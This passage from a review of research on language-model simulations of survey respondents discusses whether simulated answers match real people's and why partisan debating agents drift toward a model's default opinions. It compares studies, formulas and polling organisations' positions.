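Their other objection is that researchers may be unable to interpret a model's answers as they would a person's. When a man compares two websites and clicks 2 on a seven-point scale, a researcher takes the click as a preference because she knows what she would mean by it in his place. She would have no such grounds if an alien nudged the mouse until the screen registered a 2. A language model falls somewhere between the man and the alien because it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that a researcher can put herself in its place.

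A researcher who only wants to predict people's choices may not need to know whether a model prefers anything. If the model's ratings reliably matched people's, a company could use them to choose the better website. How the model produces its ratings matters more when the researcher wants to know why people prefer one site, because that process may be nothing like the one behind people's preferences.

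### Fluent answers and accurate ones

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe studies that treat a model's explanation of its choice as support for the simulation or as a clue to human motives. They warn that such explanations can omit parts of the prompt that demonstrably changed the answer. An explanation can therefore sound reasonable and still be wrong about the model, and whether it applies to people is a separate question.

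They make a similar complaint about studies that ask readers to tell human answers from simulated ones. Argyle and colleagues included such a test. It shows that those readers find the answers plausible, but not that the answers match what the group thinks. If readers share an outsider's idea of the group, they may find a stereotype more believable than an accurate answer.

Simulated interviews are more convincing in large numbers, because a thousand of them, tabulated by age and party, look like a survey. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details. In predicting individuals' answers, the models at best matched the table on American attitudes and did considerably worse than it on values across 63 countries. A reader could not have known this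 from the models' fluent answers alone.

Even a high accuracy score can mislead. Hullman and colleagues take the example of a researcher who wants to know how donations differ by party. The simulated difference between two groups is

$$\tilde{\beta} = \beta + (\bar{e}_1 - \bar{e}_0)$$

where β is the real difference and the two terms in brackets are the model's average errors for each group. Suppose Democrats and Republicans really give the same amount, but the model puts Democrats $5 too high and Republicans $5 too low. With equal numbers of each, its average error is zero, yet it reports a $10 gap that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

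Advocates of simulation can answer that these are faults in particular tests, and that the better studies already compare simulations with people's actual answers. People also give fluent but false answers, as did the respondents who falsely told Pew they were astronauts. Hullman and colleagues accept that human explanations can be unreliable too, but point out that researchers have had years to learn how people mislead them and how to detect it, while they are only starting to learn this about models.

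*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) concludes that because models simulate language, they can complement human participants but never replace them. That doesn't quite follow, because a survey answer is also language, and a good enough simulator of language might predict it. Researchers have to find out whether it does so on a given question.

### The circularity argument

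Researchers have no reason to trust a simulation's answers to a question until they know that the answers match people's. The obvious way to find out is to ask people, but once researchers have done that, they hardly need the simulation.

Hullman and colleagues give a formal version of this argument, based on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues. Before substituting simulated answers for human ones without correction, a researcher would generally have to establish that the study materials weren't in the model's training data, since the model might do well on familiar materials and badly on others. The researcher would also have to establish that the model's errors don't change the quantity under study, unlike the errors in the donation example. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could be sure of this would no longer need the simulation.

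Neither half of the dilemma fully holds. A simulation can still be useful where human data exist, because data on one question don't settle another. Bafna and colleagues' simulation ranked new survey questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between its ranking and the real one. Two simple statistical predictions from answers to an earlier survey reached only 0.22 and 0.19, so the simulation made better use of the human data than those methods did.

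Random sampling can justify trusting a simulation on a question nobody has put to people, contrary to what the other half of the argument assumes. Pollsters can draw conclusions about people they never interviewed because they chose the ones they did interview at random, and the same reasoning works for questions. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton (2025) applied it to economic games. A researcher first lists every version of a game that matters, varying details such as the number of players and the money at stake. People then play a random selection of these versions. The researcher uses some of the results to find the best prompt and the rest to estimate its accuracy, with a margin of error, across the whole list, including the versions nobody played. The estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the versions.

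A pollster with 500 possible questions could put 50 of them, chosen at random, to real people and compare their answers with the simulation's. If the simulation was off by three points on average for those 50, it would probably do about as well on the other 450. But the pollster still wouldn't know which of the 450 was off by fifteen points, and couldn't use the estimate to judge the simulation's accuracy on a question outside the list, such as one about a scandal that broke the following month.

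Simulations that are accurate on familiar questions may also be least accurate in the cases where they would save the most. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, suspect that the more expensive a population is to reach, the less accurate its simulated answers will be. According to Hullman and colleagues, the share of main effects that Cui and colleagues could reproduce fell from 77% to 42% in studies of sensitive topics like race and gender. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that synthetic samples recovered the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, which pollsters ask constantly, and failed on almost everything else.

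The circularity argument generally fails because researchers can measure how well accuracy transfers, but it holds for uses where no human sample is possible. Some advocates propose simulating people from the past, or experiments too harmful to run on anyone. Researchers can't, for example, draw a random sample of voters from 1850 to check the results.

Researchers also avoid this circularity when they use simulations only for pilot studies or to supplement a human sample, because the evidence still comes from real people.

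### What better models could change

Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles, which technical progress may remove, from conflicts with the purpose of research, which it can't. The practical obstacles include invented facts, a narrow range of opinions, and the lack of physical measures such as reaction times. Another is that training data become outdated. A model trained before 2018 could not have predicted how social media users' worries about privacy changed after March of that year. Letting a model search the news reduces this problem, but news of an event doesn't show how the public will react to it.

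Developers could probably reduce misportrayal and flattening too, by training models differently or giving them richer information about each person. Making models larger hasn't been enough on its own. In tests by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the most capable models exaggerated the link between identity and opinion at least as much as the smallest one.

A better model would reduce the circularity problem but not remove it. The model might be right about a new question, but researchers would still need evidence that it was. A long record of correct predictions, registered in advance, would provide some of that evidence.

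The value of taking part is separate from the accuracy of a prediction. Few people would agree to cancel an election even if a model could predict every vote perfectly. A poll has less at stake, and a government could learn a great deal from a perfect imitation of one, but the people imitated would not have told the government anything. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, takes this position in the center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but considers asking real people a core point of polling. On this view, a simulation that becomes more accurate may be more useful, but it is still not a poll.

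### The positions of polling organisations

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June so that only human beings count as participants or respondents. Researchers should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. The code doesn't forbid silicon samples or digital twins, but it requires researchers to identify simulated answers, explain how they generated them, report the number of human responses, and disclose any human checks on the AI's work. If a sample mixes human and simulated answers, readers must be able to tell that some were simulated.

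Rothschild and colleagues wrote their report as an AAPOR task force, and the association's executive council accepted it in May, though the opinions are the authors' own. They judge simulating answers to be the riskiest of the main survey tasks they considered. They accept simulated answers for clearly labelled pretests, pilot work and exploration, such as finding errors in a questionnaire's branching before real people take it. They are most worried about samples with no real respondents behind them, and avoid the term "synthetic sample" because nobody has sampled anything. They also advise researchers to test a model again for each new use and to keep testing it, since companies can change their models without notice.

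Pew has gone further than the code requires. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center does not use AI to create or model public opinion. It does run experiments, and Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. NORC, another large American survey organisation, defends human data in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

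These organisations have an interest in the outcome because their work is interviewing people. That is a reason to examine their accuracy tests closely, but it has little bearing on the labelling rule, which is only that sellers of simulated answers should say what they are selling. The task force also included researchers from Microsoft and Meta. Labels matter because other people reuse polls, often without reading how the pollster produced them. The polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it leaves synthetic polls out of its collection.

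## Do debating agents keep the opinions they were given?

An agent in a debate has to keep answering as its persona while other agents argue with it, whereas in a survey it has to do so only once. Early agents often failed to keep up their personas in debates. When Taubenfeld and colleagues had language models play Republicans and Democrats, the agents drifted toward the opinion the model gives when it isn't assigned a party. Later studies have found drift in many other models, including some from 2026. Researchers disagree about the cause, and in some studies the agents drifted just as far when they had nobody to argue with.

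### The original debates

Taubenfeld and colleagues chose gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration as topics because a 2023 Pew survey showed that Republicans and Democrats disagreed most sharply about how serious these problems were. They ran the debates on GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B. In the main version, a Republican, a Democrat and the default agent ("You are an American") debated, and each rated the problem from 0 to 10 throughout the debate.

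The default agent hardly moved, and the Republican and Democrat agents moved toward it. On gun violence, racism and climate change it leaned toward the Democrats, so the Republican moved the most. On illegal immigration it favoured neither party, and both partisans moved toward a middle position. Most of the change came in the first round, and there was little after the ninth reply. In one debate on climate change, a Republican agent called Andrew began by doubting that human activity was the only cause and warning that the proposed remedies would cripple the economy. By the end he was open to a solution that protected both the economy and the environment, though he still thought illegal immigration mattered more.

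The default agent's own arguments weren't responsible. When Taubenfeld and colleagues left it out, the partisans still shifted in the direction of its rating.

They also paired each Republican with another Republican. The paired Republicans became more moderate, with or without the default agent in the conversation, and so did pairs of Democrats. By contrast, people who already agree often become more extreme when they talk to one another, an effect known as an echo chamber.

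For comparison with humans, Taubenfeld and colleagues cite *The polarizing effect of partisan echo chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023), an experiment in which groups of Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policies. Discussion in single-party groups increased polarisation. The comparison is loose, since English voters discussing policy differ in several ways from two simulated Americans rating a problem. The agents may also have had little room to become more extreme, because their instructions gave them polarised views. An agent that starts at 9.5 out of 10 can rise by only half a point.

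Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They wrote 10 neutrally worded questions about politics, had the model write 90 more, and asked a Republican agent each of the 100 questions 20 times. Training Mistral on the 2,000 answers took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. When they repeated the debates with the same personas, the agents rated illegal immigration as more serious than before and the other three problems as less serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers moved the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged.

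The more of the model the training could alter, the larger the effect. At the end of the debate on racism, the default agent's rating was 8.4 with the original Mistral, 5.1 after the lightest fine-tuning and 1.9 after the heaviest. Adding a second kind of training, which teaches a model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating to 0.4. The heaviest fine-tuning on its own also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 59% to 49%, while the version with the second kind of training still scored 57%.

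This is good evidence that a model's training influences what its partisan agents say, even when their personas stay the same. It is weaker evidence about drift, because fine-tuning also changed the agents' starting opinions. If every agent rates climate change lower before the debate, their final ratings will probably be lower too, whatever happens during the debate.

### Three possible causes

Taubenfeld and colleagues blame the model's default position. Two other causes could produce much of the same pattern. Agents might move toward the middle of the scale, perhaps because developers train assistants to give balanced answers. Or they might move toward whoever they are talking to, because they accept one another's arguments too readily. The three causes predict different results:

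| Cause of drift | Cross-party debate | Same-party debate | Debate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the default position | The agent further from the default moves more | Both agents move toward the default | Agents move toward the new default |
| Pull toward the middle of the scale | Both agents move toward 5 | Both agents move toward 5 | Agents still move toward 5 |
| Pull toward the other speaker | The agents move toward each other | The average stays where it was | The result depends on the new starting points |

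The cross-party debates are evidence against the idea that agents drift toward the middle of the scale. If they did, a Democrat who starts at 9 and a Republican who starts at 1 should move equally far, but on three of the four topics the Republican moved much more. With Mistral, only the agent further from the default moved noticeably. The fine-tuned default agent's rating of 0.4 is also hard to reconcile with a strong pull toward 5. The debates on illegal immigration can't distinguish a pull toward the middle from a pull toward the default, because the default was already near the middle.

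The same-party debates are evidence against the explanation that the other speaker causes the shift. Two Republicans who agreed had no opposing view to move toward, yet they became more moderate. The cross-party debates are less decisive. In the three-way version, two of the three speakers usually leaned toward the Democrats, so the Republican could have shifted because it was outnumbered. The Republican also shifted in the two-way version, where it wasn't outnumbered, but the other speaker could still be the cause if the model writes better arguments for Democrats.

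The model's default position therefore explains the original results best. But Taubenfeld and colleagues never had an agent write its replies without other agents taking part. An agent's rating might have moved toward the default without any persuasion, either because the agent had written several paragraphs on the subject or because its persona made up less of the prompt as the debate grew longer.

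### Where a default position comes from

A model's default position comes from both stages of its training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The models typically differed from these groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't close the gap. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate and lower-income Americans, while the instruction-tuned models' answers were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and better-off Americans. Instruction tuning, the second stage, probably explains part of the default position's lean toward the Democrats, though these models are now several generations old.

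On factual questions, the model's default view is often the correct one. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that agents tended to converge on scientifically accurate views. This isn't surprising, because developers train models to be accurate. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that agents also tended to converge on the model's default view when the question had no correct answer, such as how serious a problem racism is, and when the model had been fine-tuned to play down climate change.

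Training on text from real people can also move the opinion that agents converge on by default. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five copies of the language model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change. Each copy learned from 725 messages expressing roughly the same opinion, and the five sets ranged from strong denial to strong concern. When agents built on these copies discussed climate change, the opinion they converged on had moved to match the messages.

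However, a model's measured default on a question can depend heavily on which neutral prompt a researcher uses. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to choose between two positions on each of eight Korean policy questions, using prompts that assigned no party. On a question about climate strategy, it chose the first position 1% of the time with no persona, 19% when told only that it was a Korean citizen, and 97% when it played 640 Koreans with full life stories.

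### The pull of the other speaker

Brockers and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure several causes at once. Two agents exchanged arguments for five rounds on one of twelve statements, such as "Pizza is better than sushi" or "Abortions should be legal". After each round the researchers measured their agreement on a scale from −2 to +2. They then split each change of opinion into four parts. Leaving out the terms that make each influence fade over time, the change for agent i talking to agent j is

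$$\Delta x_i = \alpha(x_j - x_i) + \beta_1(b - x_i) + \beta_2(2 - x_i) + \beta_3(x_{\text{first}} - x_i)$$

The first part is a pull toward the other speaker's opinion. The second is a pull toward b, the model's default opinion on that topic. The third is a tendency to agree with any statement. The fourth is a pull toward the other agent's opening opinion, and it applies only to the agent that speaks second.

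Suppose, using invented values, that the default b is +1, the pull toward the partner α is 0.1, the pull toward the default β₁ is 0.4, and the other two tendencies are absent. An agent at −2 talking to one at +2 moves up by 0.4 because of its partner and by 1.2 because of the default, ending at −0.4. Its partner moves down by 0.4 for each reason, ending at 1.2. The agent that started further from the default moves twice as far, as the Republicans did in the original debates.

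Brockers and colleagues also ran each discussion with the statement negated, to distinguish a model's opinion from a tendency to agree. A model that merely tends to agree will accept both that climate change is important and that it is not. In most of the six models they tested, the model's default opinion had the largest influence, followed by the other speaker. The estimated default varied by topic and largely matched the answer the model gave when asked alone, so a pull toward the middle of the scale can't be the general explanation. Most agents settled after one or two exchanges, except those using Grok 4.1, which stayed about as far apart as they had started.

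*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in partisan debates, using five models somewhat newer than Taubenfeld's, among them Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. Republican agents usually moved toward the Democrats, while Democrats and an agent with no party barely moved. A separate model, Mistral 7B, scored each reply in place of the agents themselves, so the evidence for the pattern doesn't depend on self-ratings alone. But the original Mistral leaned toward the Democrats in Taubenfeld's tests, and a biased judge may misread the two sides differently.

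Bandaru and colleagues' same-party debates complicate the original result. Two Llama 3.2 agents from the same party didn't form an echo chamber when they debated alone. With a neutral agent present, their opinions hardened on some topics (illegal immigration for Republicans, gun violence and abortion for Democrats). Without the neutral agent, one of the two Republicans typically dropped its persona and argued against the other. This suggests that same-party agents can also look moderate on average because one of them has changed sides. The word "debate" may not have caused this switch, because Taubenfeld and colleagues saw no significant difference when they used words such as "conversation" instead.

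Some researchers describe a more general tendency to agree. In Reza (2025), *The Social Laboratory*, two Llama 3.2 agents, an "evidence-driven analyst" and a "values-focused ethicist", debated 362 topics without any instruction to reach agreement. Their final statements had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. These numbers are hard to interpret because two statements about gun control resemble each other even when they disagree, and because the personas didn't put the agents on opposite sides. In a test with a different model, Reza told both agents to be contrarian, and they struggled to agree unless a moderator steered them toward consensus.

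*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) provides clearer evidence that other speakers influence an agent's opinions. Agents that started neutral moved toward a minority that never changed its mind, and moved further as the minority grew. They adopted the minority's way of arguing more fully than its position. They were presumably easier to move than partisans because they had no assigned opinion to defend.

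The speakers' opinions can't be the only influence, though. If agents only average their opinions with those of the group, none can leave the range the group started in. Three agents who begin at 6, 7 and 8, for example, can't reach 9 by averaging. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families do leave that range.

### Minorities and group consensus

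In most social media simulations, many agents each talk only to their neighbours. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) connected 100 agents in networks and had them debate the statement that a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part, a puzzle known as the Ship of Theseus. After hearing a neighbour's argument, an agent could accept it and move one step closer to the neighbour's opinion on a seven-point scale, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

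Half of the agents started out strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. When the agents ran on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, opinion moved toward the agreeing side in every network except the one where no agent had a neighbour from the other side. Because the two sides were the same size, opinion would not have moved toward either one if they had influenced each other equally.

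Cau and colleagues then made the agreeing side a minority of ten among 100 agents. Agreement still became the most common opinion in the network where agents had neighbours only from the other side. Each of the 90 agents in the majority at first heard only from the minority, so the influence of other speakers could explain much of this result. In networks with more contact inside each group, the minority did not win in this way.

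The results depended heavily on the model. Agents running on Gemma 3, which is similar in size to Llama, barely changed their opinions in any network until Cau and colleagues told them how opinion was divided among their neighbours. These debates used only the positive wording, so we can't tell from them whether Llama tends to agree with statements in general or favours the view that the ship is the same. Brockers and colleagues used negated statements, which can separate those two tendencies, but they tested pairs of agents rather than networks.

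The pull of the default and the pull of other speakers can also reinforce each other. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a formula borrowed from the physics of magnets. Suppose agents repeatedly choose between two options, neither of which is correct. Let m be +1 if all of them choose the first, −1 if all choose the second and 0 if they split evenly. Leaving out random noise, the next round is

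$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + \gamma/2}{T}\right)$$

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, z is how many other agents it can see, γ is the model's own bias toward the first option, and T is the temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

A small bias (γ/2T = 0.1) on its own produces a split of about 55 to 45. If conformity is weak (λz/T = 0.5), discussion moves the split to about 60 to 40, where it stays. If conformity is strong (λz/T = 2), the split passes 90 to 10 within a few rounds and settles near 98 to 2. The behaviour changes when λz/T is about 1, though the change is gradual in small groups.

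Okawa tested the formula on 11 models with two simple tasks: choosing between the symbols O and I, and assigning stereotypically male or female jobs to John or Jane. At low temperatures, small biases quickly grew into near-unanimous choices, roughly as the formula predicts. Groups that mixed different models reached a weaker consensus. The estimated strength of conformity varied widely. It was negative for the GPT models on the job task, meaning they did not follow the group.

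These agents had no personas and exchanged choices instead of arguments, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about partisans. But it does show that a default too weak to notice in one agent can decide the outcome in a group, so drift may come from the default and the other speakers together.

### Agents with nobody to argue with

A changed answer after a discussion doesn't prove that the discussion changed it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without one. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, the agents changed 37% of their own. Of the remaining answers, 29% changed to another agent's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen. The agents did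 conform, but a study that didn't first ask them to reconsider alone would have overstated how often.

These were factual questions on which the model was unsure. The rate of solo changes ranged from 12% for one DeepSeek model to 74% for a Qwen model. The closest equivalent for opinions is a study by Jang and colleagues, who applied Taubenfeld's protocol to six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1. In each debate, six simulated Koreans, three on each side of a policy question, argued for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the GPT-6 Sol agents changed sides. The discussion looked healthy, with respectful replies that increasingly addressed what others had said.

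Jang and colleagues then had the same agents write their contributions alone, seeing only their own earlier ones. With five of the six models, the rooms ended with nearly the same division of opinion as after a real exchange. Asking the question again, with no writing in between, changed 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers but left the rooms close to an even split. So most of the apparent persuasion seems to have come from the agents' own writing. Other speakers had a small effect, shifting on average about a third of an agent per room beyond what chance variation would produce.

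They also varied the agents' starting opinions. On six of seven questions, groups ended with a similar balance of opinion whether they began unanimous on one side, unanimous on the other or evenly split. Sometimes the final majority held a position that nobody had held at the start, which can't result from averaging the speakers' opinions. A pull toward the middle doesn't explain the similar outcomes either, because groups that began evenly split usually ended with a clear majority.

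The remaining explanation is that the agents returned to the model's default, though this default differs somewhat from the one that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured. It seems to be the model's usual answer for the kind of person each agent was playing, rather than a single opinion underneath all the personas. The debates ended on the side that most of the full personas had chosen beforehand, and on climate strategy that was the opposite of GPT-6 Sol's answer without a persona.

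Unlike in the partisan debates, an agent's starting position was normally its own earlier answer to the survey, and its prompt didn't mention that answer, so the agent had no record of an opinion to keep. When Jang and colleagues added one line restating the position, in every model far fewer agents changed sides.

### Committed partisans on current models

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) used personas with stronger views. Five agents firmly supported government subsidies for electric cars (one was a climate scientist who considered them a moral necessity) and five firmly opposed them. Over 20 rounds, each agent heard statements from all the others and answered six questions, three worded for subsidies and three against. The researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. In a second condition,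 the agents answered the questions 20 times without discussion. In both conditions, an agent could see its own recent opinions.

Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, the models differed:

| Model | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion | Average movement without discussion | Average movement with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
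| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Newer and more capable models were not better at keeping their opinions. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five, kept the two camps furthest apart, and its supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91. The figures are rough because each model had only three to five runs in this condition, all on one topic, but the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5 is too large to be an accident of a few runs.

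These agents needed other speakers to change sides, which seems to contradict Jang and colleagues' results, but the strength of the personas probably explains most of the difference. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used milder personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars, Claude Opus 5 agents converged almost completely without any discussion. The spread of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14, compared with 0.16 after discussion. GPT-4.1 agents with the same personas drifted further apart without discussion. The committed agents could also see their past opinions, which may have helped them hold their positions, much as the one-line reminder did in the Korean study. Taubenfeld's agents were an intermediate case, because their life stories stated their party's views but they couldn't see their earlier ratings.

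Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tested rival causes by checking which formula best predicted the mildly committed agents' opinions from round to round. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the best formula mixed each agent's starting opinion with the opinions it heard. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best formula pulled all agents toward a point slightly against subsidies. On a second topic, the four-day working week, a different formula was best for Gemini.

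These fits can't settle the question. The formula based on other speakers fit best for Claude Opus 5 with mild personas, but those same personas converged equally well without any discussion. The formula may have fit best because supporters and opponents were evenly balanced around zero, so an agent that moved toward the group's average also moved toward the middle of the scale, and toward the model's default if the model has no strong view on car subsidies.

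Agents that defend the model's own opinions rarely change them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) used GPT-5.6 and two open models to have agents without personas answer 50 questions on political and social issues and then debate them. The final choice was the same as the first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed, but their answers rarely changed. This result is expected if agents tend to drift toward the model's default opinions, since these agents started with those opinions. But they could also see their initial answers throughout the debate, and such reminders make agents more consistent anyway.

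Some agents never adopt the opinion they are assigned. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents drafted a constitution together, and one persona was assigned to act as an adversary. In two of six model families, this persona was cooperative from its first proposal, before any debate. A study that compared only the assigned and final opinions would have counted this as drift.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

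A researcher could separate the three causes by choosing starting opinions from which each would produce a different result. Suppose the model's default rating for some problem is 9 out of 10, and both agents start at 7. A pull toward the default would raise their ratings toward 9, a pull toward the middle of the scale would lower them toward 5, and a pull toward each other would leave them at 7. In most existing debates, at least two of the causes predict the same result.

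The agents would have to give the rating of 7 themselves before the debate, to confirm that they have adopted the opinion. The researcher would repeat the debates with the question reversed, so that the default is 1 and the agents start at 3. Otherwise, a tendency to agree or to give high ratings would look like a pull toward the default. Replacing one agent with a partner whose rating stays at 3 or 10 would measure the other speaker's influence.

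Every debate would also need a solo version, in which each agent writes as many replies as in the debate but sees only its own. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) pairs group and solo runs in this way. Half of the agents in each version would get a line restating their assigned opinion, because adding that line changed Jang and colleagues' results so much.

Fine-tuning would provide the strongest test if the researcher corrected the weakness in the original. The researcher would train the model until its default fell from 9 to 1, then rewrite the personas until the agents again started at 7. If the agents then dropped past 5 and kept moving toward 1, neither a pull toward the middle of the scale nor their starting points could explain the change. If they dropped just as fast in the solo version, persuasion couldn't explain it either.

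The researcher should run all of this on several current models, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-4.1 behaved so differently that the cause may not be the same in each. The tests should also use several topics and wordings, since ratings can depend on how the question is phrased. Even a clear answer would not show whether real partisans would also have changed their opinions in the same conversations.

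## Do simulated changes of mind match those of real people?

People sometimes change their minds in an argument, so agents that do so aren't necessarily unrealistic. To find out whether agents move too far or in the wrong direction, researchers need to compare them with real people who start from the same opinions and hear the same arguments. Few studies of simulated debates have done this. According to Pohl and colleagues, earlier studies compared overall results with mathematical models of opinion, with patterns of polarisation or with activity on real social media. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that researchers often judge a debate by whether the agents reach consensus, or by another model's score. A simulation could do well on all these measures even if none of its agents responded to an argument as a person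 would.

### A matched test of a single step

Pohl and colleagues tested one step of a social media simulation, in which an agent reads other people's messages and updates its opinion. Their 391 British participants were representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree): that everyone should receive a universal basic income, that penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and that drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. A randomly chosen half rated the opposite statements instead. The participants then read three comments on each topic from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They rated the statements again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.

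Six models simulated all 1,173 second ratings (391 people on three topics). Each prompt included the person's real first rating and the comments they had read.

| Model | Average difference (human minus simulated) | p-value | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
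| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

The first column of numbers can be near zero even when the model is wrong about everybody. Suppose four people end at 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the model predicts 1, 2, −2 and −1. The model gives each answer as often as the people did, and the differences of 1, −1, 1 and −1 average zero, but every prediction is wrong by one point. The last column ignores the direction of each error, so here it would be 1.

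The p-value is the probability of an average difference at least this large if the model had no systematic bias. Because they tested six models, Pohl and colleagues counted a difference as evidence of bias only if its p-value was below about 0.008, and only Llama's was. This correction reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for a model to pass. GPT-5.2 would have failed at the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers separated the results by topic and set of comments, they found further differences that had cancelled out in the total.

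Pohl and colleagues rank the models' individual errors against one another, which doesn't show how accurate the best model is. A useful comparison would be a forecast that nobody changes their mind. Its error would equal the average size of people's real changes, and a model that did no better would be no more useful than repeating each person's first rating. Some of the error is unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

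### Small changes and unconvincing comments

The spread of answers from all six models differed significantly from people's. The models generally gave too many neutral answers and too few at the ends of the scale. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. For example, if two out of ten people moved by two points and five out of ten agents moved by one, the average change would be similar (0.4 and 0.5), but a researcher relying on the agents would overestimate how many people a message influences. Pohl and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models tend to change their ratings whenever the prompt mentions the possibility, though they didn't test this.

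The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to people's. The average correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People also disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking could have matched most of them. But each model tended to favour the same comments whichever persona it played. In a large simulation, that could make one message look far more persuasive than it is.

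Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, ran a larger test using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a forum where posters ask to be persuaded. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters slightly more than the other models did. Replies with new material were more likely to persuade the posters, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Some labels may be unfair to the models, since a reply counted as a failure even if its author persuaded the poster later in the conversation.

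Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. In 37.6% of its judgements as the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply that had failed. As an observer, it made that mistake in only 8.6% of judgements, but it wrongly rejected a successful reply in 38.2%, up from 8.0%. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. Some of the open-mindedness of simulated people may therefore come from the instruction to play them.

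### The person's real starting opinion

Demographic and personality details did little to improve the simulations. Pohl and colleagues removed both from three models' prompts, leaving the person's first rating and familiarity with the topic. The average difference shrank slightly for GPT-5-Mini and grew slightly for Qwen3-32B and Llama. This comparison is weak evidence, because details about individuals should mainly improve predictions for individuals, and errors in those predictions can cancel out in an average. A better reason to doubt these personas is that part-time employment was the only demographic or personality detail that predicted how the real participants' opinions changed.

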